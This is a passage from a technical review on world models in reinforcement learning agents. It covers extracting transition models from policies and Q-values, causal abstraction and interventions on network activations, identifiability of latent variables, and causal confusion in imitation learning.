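| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, contrastive | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |
| world2vec, Gaussian | 96.1% | 434 | 570 | 221 |

Longer training rollouts made a large difference. On CartPole, lengthening them from 1 step to 20 raised the LRC of the Gaussian version from 0% to 86.4%. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that their model solves Pendulum and Reacher, but neither version solved CartPole from images. When they replaced the images with scrambled positions and angles, both versions solved it, with rewards of about 700 to 850.

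The CartPole results also show why LRC needs a decoding test. In a separate evaluation, the Gaussian version had an LRC of 88.9%, but a probe recovered the true state with an R² of only 0.39. The contrastive version had an LRC of 95.2% and an R² of 0.80. High LRC is less surprising for world2vec than for the other models, because its training directly reduces the errors that LRC measures.

The table's score of 0% for LeWM on Reacher comes from a model trained on LeWM's original data, which differed from the test episodes. That model still reached 81.6% of nearby goals in LeWM's own planning test. A copy trained on the same data as world2vec had an LRC of 95.2%, but it earned a reward of only 21 and reached 14.7% of the goals. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the planner led this copy into states that are rare in episodes of random actions, where its predictions may be poor. Measuring LRC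 on random actions would not reveal poor predictions in those states.

Another experiment replaced the network that predicts change with a short list of polynomial terms, so that a person could read the learned dynamics as equations. The polynomial version predicted about as well as a neural network on 71 simulated chaotic systems, which involved no images or actions. For one of the ten systems with the best rollouts, the researchers converted the result back into the original coordinates and wrote out its equations. They had to set a limit on the polynomials' complexity in advance.

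Success on such small systems does not show that the approach will work for a robot that handles many objects. *WorldSimProbe* (2026) proposes a test for world models that generate videos of robot manipulation. The test checks whether the robot's motion in the video matches the action the model received and whether objects respond only to that motion. A video in which a cup slides away before the gripper touches it fails, even if the video looks realistic.

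## Can a model of the environment be extracted from an agent that was never given one?

DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM each have a separate world model, which researchers can run and compare with a simulator. A model-free agent has no such component. But if it can reach many different goals, its choices must depend on what its actions do, and it may be possible to infer the environment's transition probabilities from those choices. Two mathematical results give conditions under which this can be done, one using only the agent's actions and the other using its Q-values.

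### Reading probabilities from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal along with the state. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach square 3, then return to square 1", and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also allow the agent to succeed by completing either of two sequences. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules stay the same over time, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and does not choose at random.

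The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

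If P is 0.5 and δ is 0, an agent that handles goals of depth 51 determines the probability to within 0.1, and one that handles depth 201 determines it to within 0.05. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which achieves only a tenth of the best success rate, has an error of at most 0.1 if it maintains that rate up to depth 501. The bound is much less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, so the agent may treat a 1% risk as nonexistent.

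The proof uses the agent's first action when it is given an either-or goal. Suppose the corridor has no exits and a slippery floor, so a step right from square 2 reaches square 3 only with probability P. The agent has to try this step ten times, going back to square 2 after each try. It succeeds if it starts by stepping right and then reaches square 3 at most *k* times in the ten tries, or if it starts by stepping left and then reaches square 3 more than *k* times. The first step only signals which alternative the agent is pursuing. The agent cannot affect how often it slips, so it should pick the more likely alternative. The table shows the chances if P is 0.7.

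| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Best opening step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Left |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Left |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Right |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Right |

The agent switches at 7 out of 10, which suggests a probability of about 0.7. More tries give a finer estimate, but *N* tries require a goal of depth 2*N* + 1, so the 10 tries here require a depth of 21. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the less likely of two alternatives if it is at least half as likely as the other. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

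An agent that is competent only at immediate goals need not encode transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve on the very next step, its choices give no bounds on any transition probability. In an environment where all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal for every one-step goal, whatever the probabilities are. The agent's choices are always consistent with such an environment, so they cannot rule out any value for those probabilities.

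### What does the theorem cover?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues recovers probabilities that someone could use to simulate the environment. They contrast it with the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often take to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. They object that the 1970 theorem shows only, under strong assumptions, that such a controller acts deterministically, and that a controller that always takes the same action could qualify.

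The extraction was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them, but the extraction still worked well on average.

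However, these agents were model-based. Each learned the transition probabilities from its data and planned with them, and the extraction method used only the resulting choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one, but not that model-free agents have models.

The theorem also requires an agent that accepts many different goals. The agents that play CoinRun or Breakout have no input for a goal, so they can't be given an either-or goal. According to a later paper by Letcher and colleagues, recovering the whole model requires an agent to be competent at roughly *d* × *n*² × *m* goals, where *d* is the depth and *n* and *m* now stand for the numbers of states and actions. For the random environment at depth 50, that is 100,000 goals.

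*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their actions and to environments they see only in part. Randomizing its actions therefore does not let an agent avoid learning its environment. Cifuentes also proves the result for agents with less general abilities.

### Different environments with the same values

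A Q-value carries more information than a choice of action. The Q-learner's table for the original corridor doesn't record where a step leads, but someone who knows the rewards and the discount of 0.9 can work it out. Stepping left from square 2 has a Q-value of 0.729 and brings no immediate reward, so the next state must be worth 0.729 / 0.9 = 0.81. Only square 1 has that value, so the step leads there.

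This stops working if two states have the same value. Suppose the corridor also has an alcove worth 0.81. The table would be the same whether the step left led to square 1 or to the alcove. Different models of the environment that yield the same values are called value equivalent, and they can't be distinguished from the values alone. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats this as an advantage for planning, but it is an obstacle for someone who wants to know what an agent has learned about its environment.

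A second goal can remove the ambiguity. If the agent also has Q-values for reaching the alcove, square 1 and the alcove have different values for that goal, and the Q-value for stepping left must match one of them.

### Solving the Bellman equation for the transitions

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, turn this idea into a general method called P-learning. (Richens is an author of both papers.) For a goal *g*, they write the Bellman equation as

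Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g)

The sum is over possible next states. M(s′, g) is the value of next state s′ for goal g, which is the reward for arriving there plus the discounted value from then on. Q-learning adjusts the Q-values to fit the environment, whereas P-learning keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts the transition probabilities until the equation holds for all goals. P-learning needs the agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward for each goal, but no new experience from the environment.

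Suppose an action leads to one of two states, A or B. For the first goal, both states are worth 0.9, so the action has a Q-value of 0.9 whatever the probabilities are. For a second goal, A is worth 1.0 and B is worth 0.5, and the agent's Q-value for the action is 0.85. If *p* is the probability of A, then

1.0p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.85

and *p* is 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for B. P-learning might start with a guess of 50% each, which implies a Q-value of 0.75. That is too low, so it shifts probability towards A until the two sides match.

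The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the Q-values and on how much the states differ in value. If the agent's Q-value were 0.80 instead of 0.85, *p* would come out as 0.6 instead of 0.7. If B were worth 0.9 for the second goal, the correct Q-value would be 0.97, and the same error of 0.05 would lower *p* from 0.7 to 0.2.

Letcher and colleagues prove how many goals are enough when the Q-values are exact. In a finite deterministic environment, one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards, because each state then has a different value. If actions have random outcomes, the general guarantee requires as many goals as there are states. If each action can lead to at most *N* states and we know which ones, *N* − 1 goals are enough for almost any rewards, which is why the second goal alone was enough in the example. Changing the discount or the policy instead of the goal is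 not enough in general.

With too few goals, many models fit the Q-values equally well, and the one P-learning returns depends on its starting guess. Someone who looks only at the output could mistake part of that guess for something the agent had learned.

### How well does P-learning work?

FourRooms is a grid of four connected rooms with 68 open squares. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to reach some of these squares and extracted a model of the environment from each agent. They then computed new policies inside these models for two tasks the agents had never trained on, one of which was reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe square.

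| Version | Effect of an action | Training goals | Return on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One step in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Chosen direction half the time, each side a quarter of the time | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As in the deterministic version, but four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

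The researchers made extraction easier in the first two versions. In the deterministic one, they added random noise to the rewards so that no two squares would be worth the same. In the windy one, they built into the method the rule that the agent could only stay put or move to a neighbouring square. They did neither in the teleporting version, and 20 goals is far fewer than the 68 that the theory requires for a guarantee.

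In Reacher, the two-jointed arm, the four training goals were positions for the fingertip. On a normalized scale, the squared error was 0.57 for the agents' Q-values and 0.00012 for the extracted model. One possible reason for the difference is that small errors can add up over many steps in a Q-value, while P-learning uses only the relation between one step and the next. However, the arm hardly moves in a single step, so even a model that predicted no change might have a small error, and P-learning's network starts out close to that prediction.

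The planning test is more convincing. Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model for three unseen goals: a fingertip position twice as far out as any in training, a specific pair of joint angles, and a specific pair of joint speeds. All three policies were close to optimal in the real environment. The agents had never been rewarded for speed, but the arm's speed affects where the fingertip will be, so the Q-values for positions depend on speed too.

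They also trained Reacher agents with 42 combinations of network width and depth, using ten seeds for each. Agents with higher returns had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between performance and accuracy. We would expect this if better Q-values lead to better extraction. The correlation does not show that the agents performed well because they used a model, since larger networks could improve both performance and accuracy.

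In another experiment, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach positions in MountainCar and another to reach velocities. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. They take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But the two models also share most of their errors, and some of those errors may come from the extraction, which used the same kind of network and the same settings both times.

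P-learning has not been tried in very large finite environments, and it cannot be used on agents that learn no Q-values. The theory does not cover environments that the agent observes only partially.

### Information without a mechanism

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a world model. They add that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes such a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The corridor table illustrates the difference. Its six numbers, together with the rewards, determine where each step leads, so a person can work out a destination by dividing 0.729 by 0.9 and looking for a matching square. But no entry stores a destination, and the Q-learner never works one out, since it only picks the larger number in a row.

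The extracted model can change without any change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose we raise the table's entry for stepping left from square 2, which is 0.729, to 0.81. In the extracted model, that step now leads to a state worth 0.9, which is square 2 itself, as if the agent had walked into a wall. The agent still steps right, because that is worth 0.9.

A neural network might work like the table, or it might predict next states internally and compute its Q-values from them. The second design can be much more compact. In deterministic FourRooms, a table of Q-values for every square, action and goal has 68 × 4 × 68 = 18,496 entries, while a list of where each action leads from each square has 272. Letcher and colleagues cite a proof that in some environments the transitions are exponentially simpler to represent than the best Q-values. This compactness makes an internal model plausible in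 an agent with many goals, but the extraction would give the same result for either design.

Researchers have to look inside the network for evidence of a mechanism, as they did with the Sokoban agent. The theorem gives them a reason to look there. A policy is a function of the network's activations, so if the policy determines the transition probabilities, the activations must carry that information too, though possibly in a form that no simple probe can read.

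Extraction can also miss knowledge that a probe would find. An agent might predict its environment accurately but plan too badly to pass the theorem's test of competence. But Richens and colleagues point out that their method uses only the policy, so it avoids the risk that a probe computed the answer itself. The researcher must still list the states and actions and write the goals in terms of them.

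Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, use a different test. They trained an agent with PPO in the survival game Crafter, then changed one thing in a state, kept the rest fixed, and recorded how the value estimate changed. They conclude that the value function forms a world model after enough training. These responses can show which features of a state affect the value and whether the effect makes sense. But if the estimate falls when an enemy appears, the network may have learned only that enemies reduce future reward, without predicting where the enemy will go. Because of value equivalence, even a perfect value function for one goal can be consistent with different predictions of the enemy's movement.

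### A model of the environment or of the agent's own routine?

An agent can predict what happens next without having a model of its environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a model can predict: the observations that would follow any sequence of actions, the actions the agent would take after any sequence of observations, and what happens when this particular agent acts in this environment.

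Their example has a hidden bit and two actions. "Reset" sets the bit by a fair coin flip, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. Suppose the readings are right 80% of the time. After a reset and one reading of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 80%. If the agent holds and reads 1 again, the probability rises to 94%, and after a third 1 it is 98.5%. The agent can hold any number of times, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, one for each degree of certainty.

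Suppose a simple controller runs this environment. It resets, holds once or twice, and resets again. Baltieri and colleagues show that a model with five states can predict everything that happens while this controller is running. A model of the environment restricted to what the controller does needs six states, because it has an extra one for actions the controller would never take at that point.

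A network trained on the controller's behaviour could therefore make perfect predictions with a few states but be unable to usefully predict what follows a third hold in a row. A researcher who probed it only on ordinary runs might conclude that it had learned the environment. This resembles policy confounding, in which an agent's own routine hides what it has failed to learn. The either-or goals of Richens and colleagues reduce this problem because they require the agent to try the same action many times, even if it normally wouldn't. Baltieri and colleagues have not yet applied their distinction to trained networks.

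### Many models behind the same behaviour

Models with different forms can fit even a complete account of which observations follow which actions. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study world models that researchers build as test environments for AI agents. An agent in such an environment receives only the outcomes of its actions, so it cannot distinguish two models that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

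The hidden bit has at least three such models. One stores the bit and needs two states. Another stores the probability that the bit is 1, given the readings so far, and needs infinitely many states. A third stores the complete history of actions and readings. Rosas and colleagues prove that such a history is always a valid world model, though a very wasteful one. All three produce the same readings, but a probe for the bit, for the probability or for an old reading would give different results on each model.

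Rosas and colleagues find a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. Some models save memory by using quasi-probabilities, which can be negative, so their states can't be interpreted in the ordinary way as possible situations or degrees of belief. Among models whose states an agent could work out from its own history, the standard form is the ε-transducer, which treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. Researchers can look for this specific pattern in a network's activations, as long as the network has learned the whole environment and not just its usual routine.

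A model that predicts well may also be poorly suited to explaining a failure, because a researcher has to reason from the bad outcome back to earlier states to find where it began. Rosas and colleagues call this reverse interpretability and work out which models can run backwards in time. No single model is best for all three of saving memory, showing what an agent could learn, and tracing a failure to its source.

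## Can internal representations be tied to the causal structure of the environment?

A model can accurately predict what follows an action even if the numbers inside it don't match the separate quantities that affect one another in the environment. Calling a network's representation causal can therefore mean several things. Suppose a world model predicts how far a cart will roll after a push. In the environment, a harder push makes the cart faster, and a faster cart rolls farther. In the network, raising a certain activation changes the predicted distance. A third claim is that this activation corresponds to the cart's speed, so that changing the activation alone alters the prediction just as changing the speed alters the real distance. The third claim can be false even if the first two are true. For example, if the network learned to predict longer rolls in brighter rooms, an activation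 for brightness would affect its predictions, although brightness doesn't move carts.

### A causal model of a cart

A structural causal model, as Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) define it in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, has three parts. A graph has arrows from causes to effects, an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution covers the noise terms. A model of the cart might have a push *A*, a speed *V* and a distance *D*:

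A := U_A
V := 2A + U_V
D := 3V + U_D

The noise U_V could be a gust of wind. With a push of 1 and no other noise, the speed is 2 and the distance is 6.

An intervention replaces an equation. Setting the speed to 5, written do(V = 5), replaces the second equation, so the distance becomes 15 and the push stays at 1. Carrying the cart to a distance of 15 replaces the third equation and doesn't affect the speed. But someone who only observes a distance of 15 can infer that the speed was probably about 5. Observing a variable gives information about both its causes and its effects, while intervening on it changes only its effects.

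### The test for a causal abstraction

Causal abstraction compares a detailed system, such as a network, with a simpler causal model. It needs a map τ that turns the network's activations into values of the simple model's variables, and a map ω that translates each intervention *i* on the network into one on the simple model. Intervening and then mapping must give the same result as mapping and then intervening:

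τ(network after i) = simple model after ω(i)

If there is randomness, both sides are probability distributions. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, measure the mismatch between them as the abstraction error.

Suppose the cart's world model has two activations, h₁ and h₂, which both always equal the speed, and the model predicts a distance of 3h₁. A probe can recover the speed perfectly from either activation. A push of 1 makes both activations 2, and we then set one of them to 5.

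| Activation that supposedly represents speed | Network's prediction after the change | Simple model after do(V = 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 15 | 15 | Pass |
| h₂ | 6 | 15 | Fail |

Passing this test shows that the simple model describes the network. To find out whether it also describes the environment, we have to give the real cart a speed of 5 and measure how far it goes. If the track slopes upwards and the cart stops at 12, the explanation of the network is still faithful, but the network's prediction is wrong. The velocity edits in the two-disc model tested this too, since the edited predictions had to match the simulator. Latent rollout consistency checks a similar equation for whole latent states and actions, without identifying what any single activation represents.

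A match can also depend on the conditions. If h₁ never rises above 10, the network agrees with the simple model in ordinary weather but not in a storm. Felekis and colleagues therefore look for maps with a low worst-case error over a range of noise distributions near the observed one.

In real networks, a variable is often spread over many activations. Distributed alignment search looks for a change of coordinates that separates it out. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the resulting edit as

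ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − S)W h + S W h′]

Here *W* is a learned, invertible matrix that changes the coordinates, and *S* selects the coordinates assigned to the variable. The edit takes these coordinates from a second run, h′, keeps the rest from the first run, *h*, and converts the result back to the original coordinates. The score is the share of edits after which the network's output matches the simple model's. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that activation patching, steering and sparse autoencoders fit the same framework.

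### Why prediction does not identify the variables

The cart example began with a known list of variables. A world model trained on images has to find its own, and accurate prediction may not be enough to single out the right ones. Suppose two carts on parallel tracks have positions x₁ and x₂, which are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating these coordinates by 45 degrees gives

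z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2,  z₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

The probability of a pair of positions depends only on x₁² + x₂², which equals z₁² + z₂². So z₁ and z₂ are also independent and normally distributed, and a decoder that undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same probabilities. If both carts drift by the same rule, z₁ and z₂ follow that rule too, so watching the carts over time doesn't help.

An action can give us a reason to choose between the two descriptions. If it pushes only the first cart by 1, the positions change by (1, 0), while the rotated coordinates change by (0.71, −0.71). Both descriptions predict the outcome correctly, but the action changes one position and both rotated coordinates. To prefer the positions on this basis, we have to assume that actions affect few variables at a time. If one action moved both carts in the same direction and another moved them in opposite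 directions, the same assumption would favour z₁ and z₂.

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove when a model can recover the environment's variables without such help. LeJEPA trains representations of related observations to agree and pushes their overall distribution towards a Gaussian (normal) one. In worlds where the variables change by a fixed rule with added noise, this is guaranteed to recover them, up to a rotation or reflection, if and only if they are Gaussian. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) points out that planning with the recovered variables is exact if the cost doesn't change when the state is rotated. A linear probe can also recover the first cart's position exactly, as (z₁ − z₂)/√2, but no single latent number represents it.

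### What interventions can identify

*Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) divides causal representation learning into recovering the hidden variables from observations and finding the causal links between them. The main results differ in what data they require and what they assume about how the variables produce the observations.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang, 2022) uses the range of values that each variable can take. If someone clamps the first cart at the same place in many pictures, a latent number that depends only on that cart stays constant, while z₁ and z₂ still vary with the second cart. When interventions set a variable exactly, the method recovers the affected variables up to their order, offset and scale. With imperfect interventions, each recovered variable may still be mixed with a few others. The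 survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) adds that observations alone identify the variables only up to linear mixing and an offset, and that even this result assumes a polynomial relation between variables and observations.

Other results drop such restrictions but need more interventions. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that, under certain technical conditions, ordinary observations and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough when there are two variables. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) covers any number of variables if there are two perfect interventions on each. Its method has been tested only on synthetic data.

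A causal model may give wrong answers about interventions even if it recovers the right variables. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs such a case, in which the variables are identifiable up to order and scale. Ruling this out requires further assumptions.

### Learning from what each action changes

A reinforcement-learning agent intervenes whenever it acts. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, use this to learn variables that the agent can control independently. Their method compares what happens after an action *a* with what happens after a₀, the action of doing nothing. If *a* affects only variable *j*, everything else cancels:

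log [T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀)] = log [T(s′ⱼ | s, a) / T(s′ⱼ | s, a₀)]

*T* is the transition probability, *x* is the image, *s* is the true state and *s′ⱼ* is the next value of variable *j*. In the cart example, the second cart drifts the same way whether or not the agent pushes the first, so the ratio depends only on the first cart.

The method recovers each variable up to order and a possibly nonlinear change of scale if four main conditions hold. The image must determine the state, each variable must respond noticeably to some action, the learned transitions must be accurate, and each action's difference from doing nothing must depend on at most one learned variable. Training does not enforce the last condition directly, but Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that their objective favours it.

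The test used images from three small grid worlds and measured how well each learned variable predicted each true one. A perfect result would give an average R² of 1 for matched pairs and 0 for the strongest mismatches. In DoorKey, where an agent uses a key to open a door, the scores were 0.57 and 0.25. Part of the shortfall is expected, because the agent cannot move the door and so nothing in the method favors a separate variable for its position. Removing the comparison with doing nothing lowered the first score only to 0.51, which is within the variation between training runs. The method did better than the alternatives overall, but this test is weak evidence that the comparison with doing nothing is the reason.

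The arrows in a causal graph can also depend on the state. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, learn a separate graph for each such situation and reward the agent for intervening where the graph is uncertain. Their result for a single graph requires that, for every arrow, some intervention targets exactly one of its two ends. But they start with the variables already given.

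### Causal confusion in imitation learning

An agent that learns only by copying an expert can't intervene, and it may mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on.

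Suppose the driver brakes in frames 41 to 50 of a 100-frame recording, and the light turns on and off one frame after the brakes do. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in frames 41 and 51, so it is 98% accurate. If a network with this rule drives by itself, the light never comes on and the car never brakes.

To test for this effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in MountainCar, in a hopping-robot task and in three Atari games. Agents with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the other agents but scored lower when they played. The researchers also cite an earlier driving experiment with the same pattern:

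| Network's input | Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Images only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

In the brake-light example, patching would correctly show that an activation representing the light makes the network brake. To discover that the network has cause and effect reversed, somebody has to switch on the light and see whether the expert brakes.

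To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network on all 2ⁿ possible choices of inputs from *n* candidate causes. A list *G* of ones and zeros marks which inputs the network may use. They then either asked the expert what to do in states where the resulting policies disagreed, or ran the policies and compared their rewards. The first approach needed far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger.

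*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that these tests used simple environments with a deliberately added distraction. It focuses on agents that copy the previous action and corrects them without access to the environment during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead varies the expert's starting state. It proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never hides an input that really influences the expert.

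### Must a robust agent learn a causal model?

In causal confusion, an agent can do well in familiar conditions despite having the wrong causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model.

They consider an agent that makes a single decision after being told how the environment has changed. Each change is either a local intervention or a random mixture of local interventions. A local intervention fixes a variable or alters its value by a rule that ignores the other variables. The agent's decision cannot affect the environment, but the best decision must depend on the environment.

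For example, a robot must choose its speed without seeing the floor. Driving fast earns 1 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, and driving slowly always earns 0.6, so the robot should drive fast if the chance of a wet floor is below 40%. We tell it that it will rain with probability *q* and that otherwise somebody will dry the floor. If the robot switches to driving slowly at *q* = 0.5, then 0.5 × P(wet | rain) = 0.4, so rain wets the floor with probability 0.8. Next, we tell it that there will be no rain with probability *q* and that otherwise somebody will wet the floor. If the robot switches to driving fast at *q* = 2/3, the floor is wet with probability 0.1 when it doesn't rain. The difference between 0.8 and 0.1 shows that rain affects the floor.

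The proof uses such switching points to recover the arrows and probabilities for everything that affects the agent's reward. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a forum post, explains the intuition: to keep its reward high, the agent has to account for the direct causes of the reward, then for the causes of those causes, and so on. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones, such as one where a variable changes how much the reward varies but not its average.

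The agent may also fall slightly short of the best reward. If the robot can fall short by up to 0.04, it may switch anywhere between *q* = 0.45 and 0.55, so our first estimate could range from 0.73 to 0.89. For small losses, the error grows in proportion to the loss, and the recovered graph may omit weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions after a change.

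The theorem requires competence under every local change to every relevant variable. An agent that handles fewer changes may have learned only part of the causal structure. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect the environment, as a robot's actions usually do.

### Where is the causal model?

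Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, because anyone with the policy could use it to answer the same causal questions. Like the 2025 extraction theorem, this result does not imply that any layer represents the causal model. We calculated the probability of 0.8 ourselves, from the point where the robot's choice changes. For an agent that retrains after every change, the theorem implies only that its old and new training data together contain the causal information.

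*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that if an agent performs well on average on suitable goals in a fully observed environment, its choices are enough to recover the approximate probabilities of each action's effects. But these probabilities don't generally show how parts of the state affect each other within a single step. For example, if an action switches on two lamps at once, the probabilities may not show whether the first lamp triggered the second or one switch controls both.

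Transition probabilities may also not be enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose an agent slips half the time whether it steps left or right, and this time it steps left and slips. If both sides always freeze together, it would also have slipped on the right. If they freeze independently, the chance that it would have slipped on the right is 50%. The transition probabilities are the same in both environments, so even a perfect model of them is not enough to determine what would have happened.

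### A small causal model of success and failure

Kekić and colleagues apply causal abstraction to whole episodes. They add a small random change to each action of a trained policy and record the states, actions and total reward. Their method reduces the episode to two variables, a learned cause *Z* and the total reward *Y*, with an arrow from *Z* to *Y*. One map calculates *Z* from the states and actions, and another calculates how a change to the actions shifts *Z*. Training makes this two-variable model match the full system's response to these changes as closely as possible. For example, if a stronger push near the end raises *Z* by 0.5, and each unit of *Z* adds 3 to the reward, the model predicts a gain of 1.5.

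The method computes *Z* as a sum of separate contributions from each quantity at each time step, so that a person can see, for example, that a certain joint angle late in the episode lowers *Z*. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact solution is unique up to scale and offset if *Z* affects the reward and the noise is additive and meets some technical conditions. In practice, they expect only approximate solutions.

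One policy for swinging up a pendulum did better clockwise than counterclockwise, although the task is symmetrical. Another tended to let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the small model correctly indicated that more torque in the opposite direction would help. In simulated robot table tennis, the method showed that the arm earned low rewards when it swung too early, and that balls bouncing near the net or towards the outer edge of the table were harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern.

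The experiments changed only the actions, so the finding about the balls relies on ordinary variation between launches. The method also treats the policy as a black box, so it can show that swinging early lowers the score, but not which activations make the arm swing early.

### Causes as minimal conditions

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger et al., 2026) simplifies the environment instead of the episode, starting from a complete list of the environment's states and transition probabilities. In one example, an electric taxi must deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. This environment has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about 10 million on a 100 × 100 grid.

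A cause here is a minimal set of conditions that guarantees an outcome. Suppose a taxi always fails when its battery is low and it is far from the charger, but neither condition is enough alone. The two together are a cause, but adding "and the passenger is on board" would not give another cause, because that condition is unnecessary. In a structural causal model, by contrast, a cause is something whose change alters the effect.

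The method groups states that share the same causes, builds a smaller model from the groups and solves it. On many standard problems, the smaller model led to nearly optimal policies, and causes found in small versions often carried over to larger ones. But the method first has to analyse the whole environment, which takes a lot of computation. It also assumes someone has already chosen meaningful state variables, such as battery charge and position.

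### Choosing the variables

There may be no single correct list of variables to look for in a network. If a spring joins two carts of equal mass, their positions affect each other, but their midpoint and the gap between them change independently, so a physicist might well use those two quantities instead. A network that uses them too represents the environment correctly, yet a search for one activation that tracks the first cart's position would find nothing.

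Kekić and colleagues chose to describe the pendulum by its angle instead of the horizontal and vertical coordinates that the environment provides. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues let the agent's actions determine the variables, but this leaves out whatever the agent cannot control.

### Interventions outside the usual range

Grant and colleagues show that editing activations can push them outside the range a network normally produces. Suppose a network has two activations whose values always form a point within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first activation from (1, 0) into a run with (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. The researchers measured similar departures from the normal range in language models after distributed alignment search, steering along average differences, and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction.

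Such a departure is harmless if later layers ignore it. But suppose the network has a unit that turns on only when the sum of the two activations exceeds 1.5. Inside the circle, the sum never exceeds 1.41, so the unit stays off. The patched activations sum to 2 and switch it on. If the unit then produces the expected action, the patch seems to confirm the explanation, although the network never chooses actions this way in ordinary use. Grant and colleagues reduce the problem with an extra training term that keeps edited activations close to natural ones, which they describe as a first step.

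### Several abstractions of one network

One network can also pass the test for several causal models. Suppose a layer holds three thruster forces, 1, 2 and 3, and the network outputs their sum, 6. One model adds the first two forces, then the third. Another adds the last two, then the first. Raising the first model's intermediate sum from 3 to 5 gives an output of 8, and so does raising the second model's from 5 to 7. We can make both changes in the network with linear edits, so both models pass, although the network computes neither sum as a separate step.

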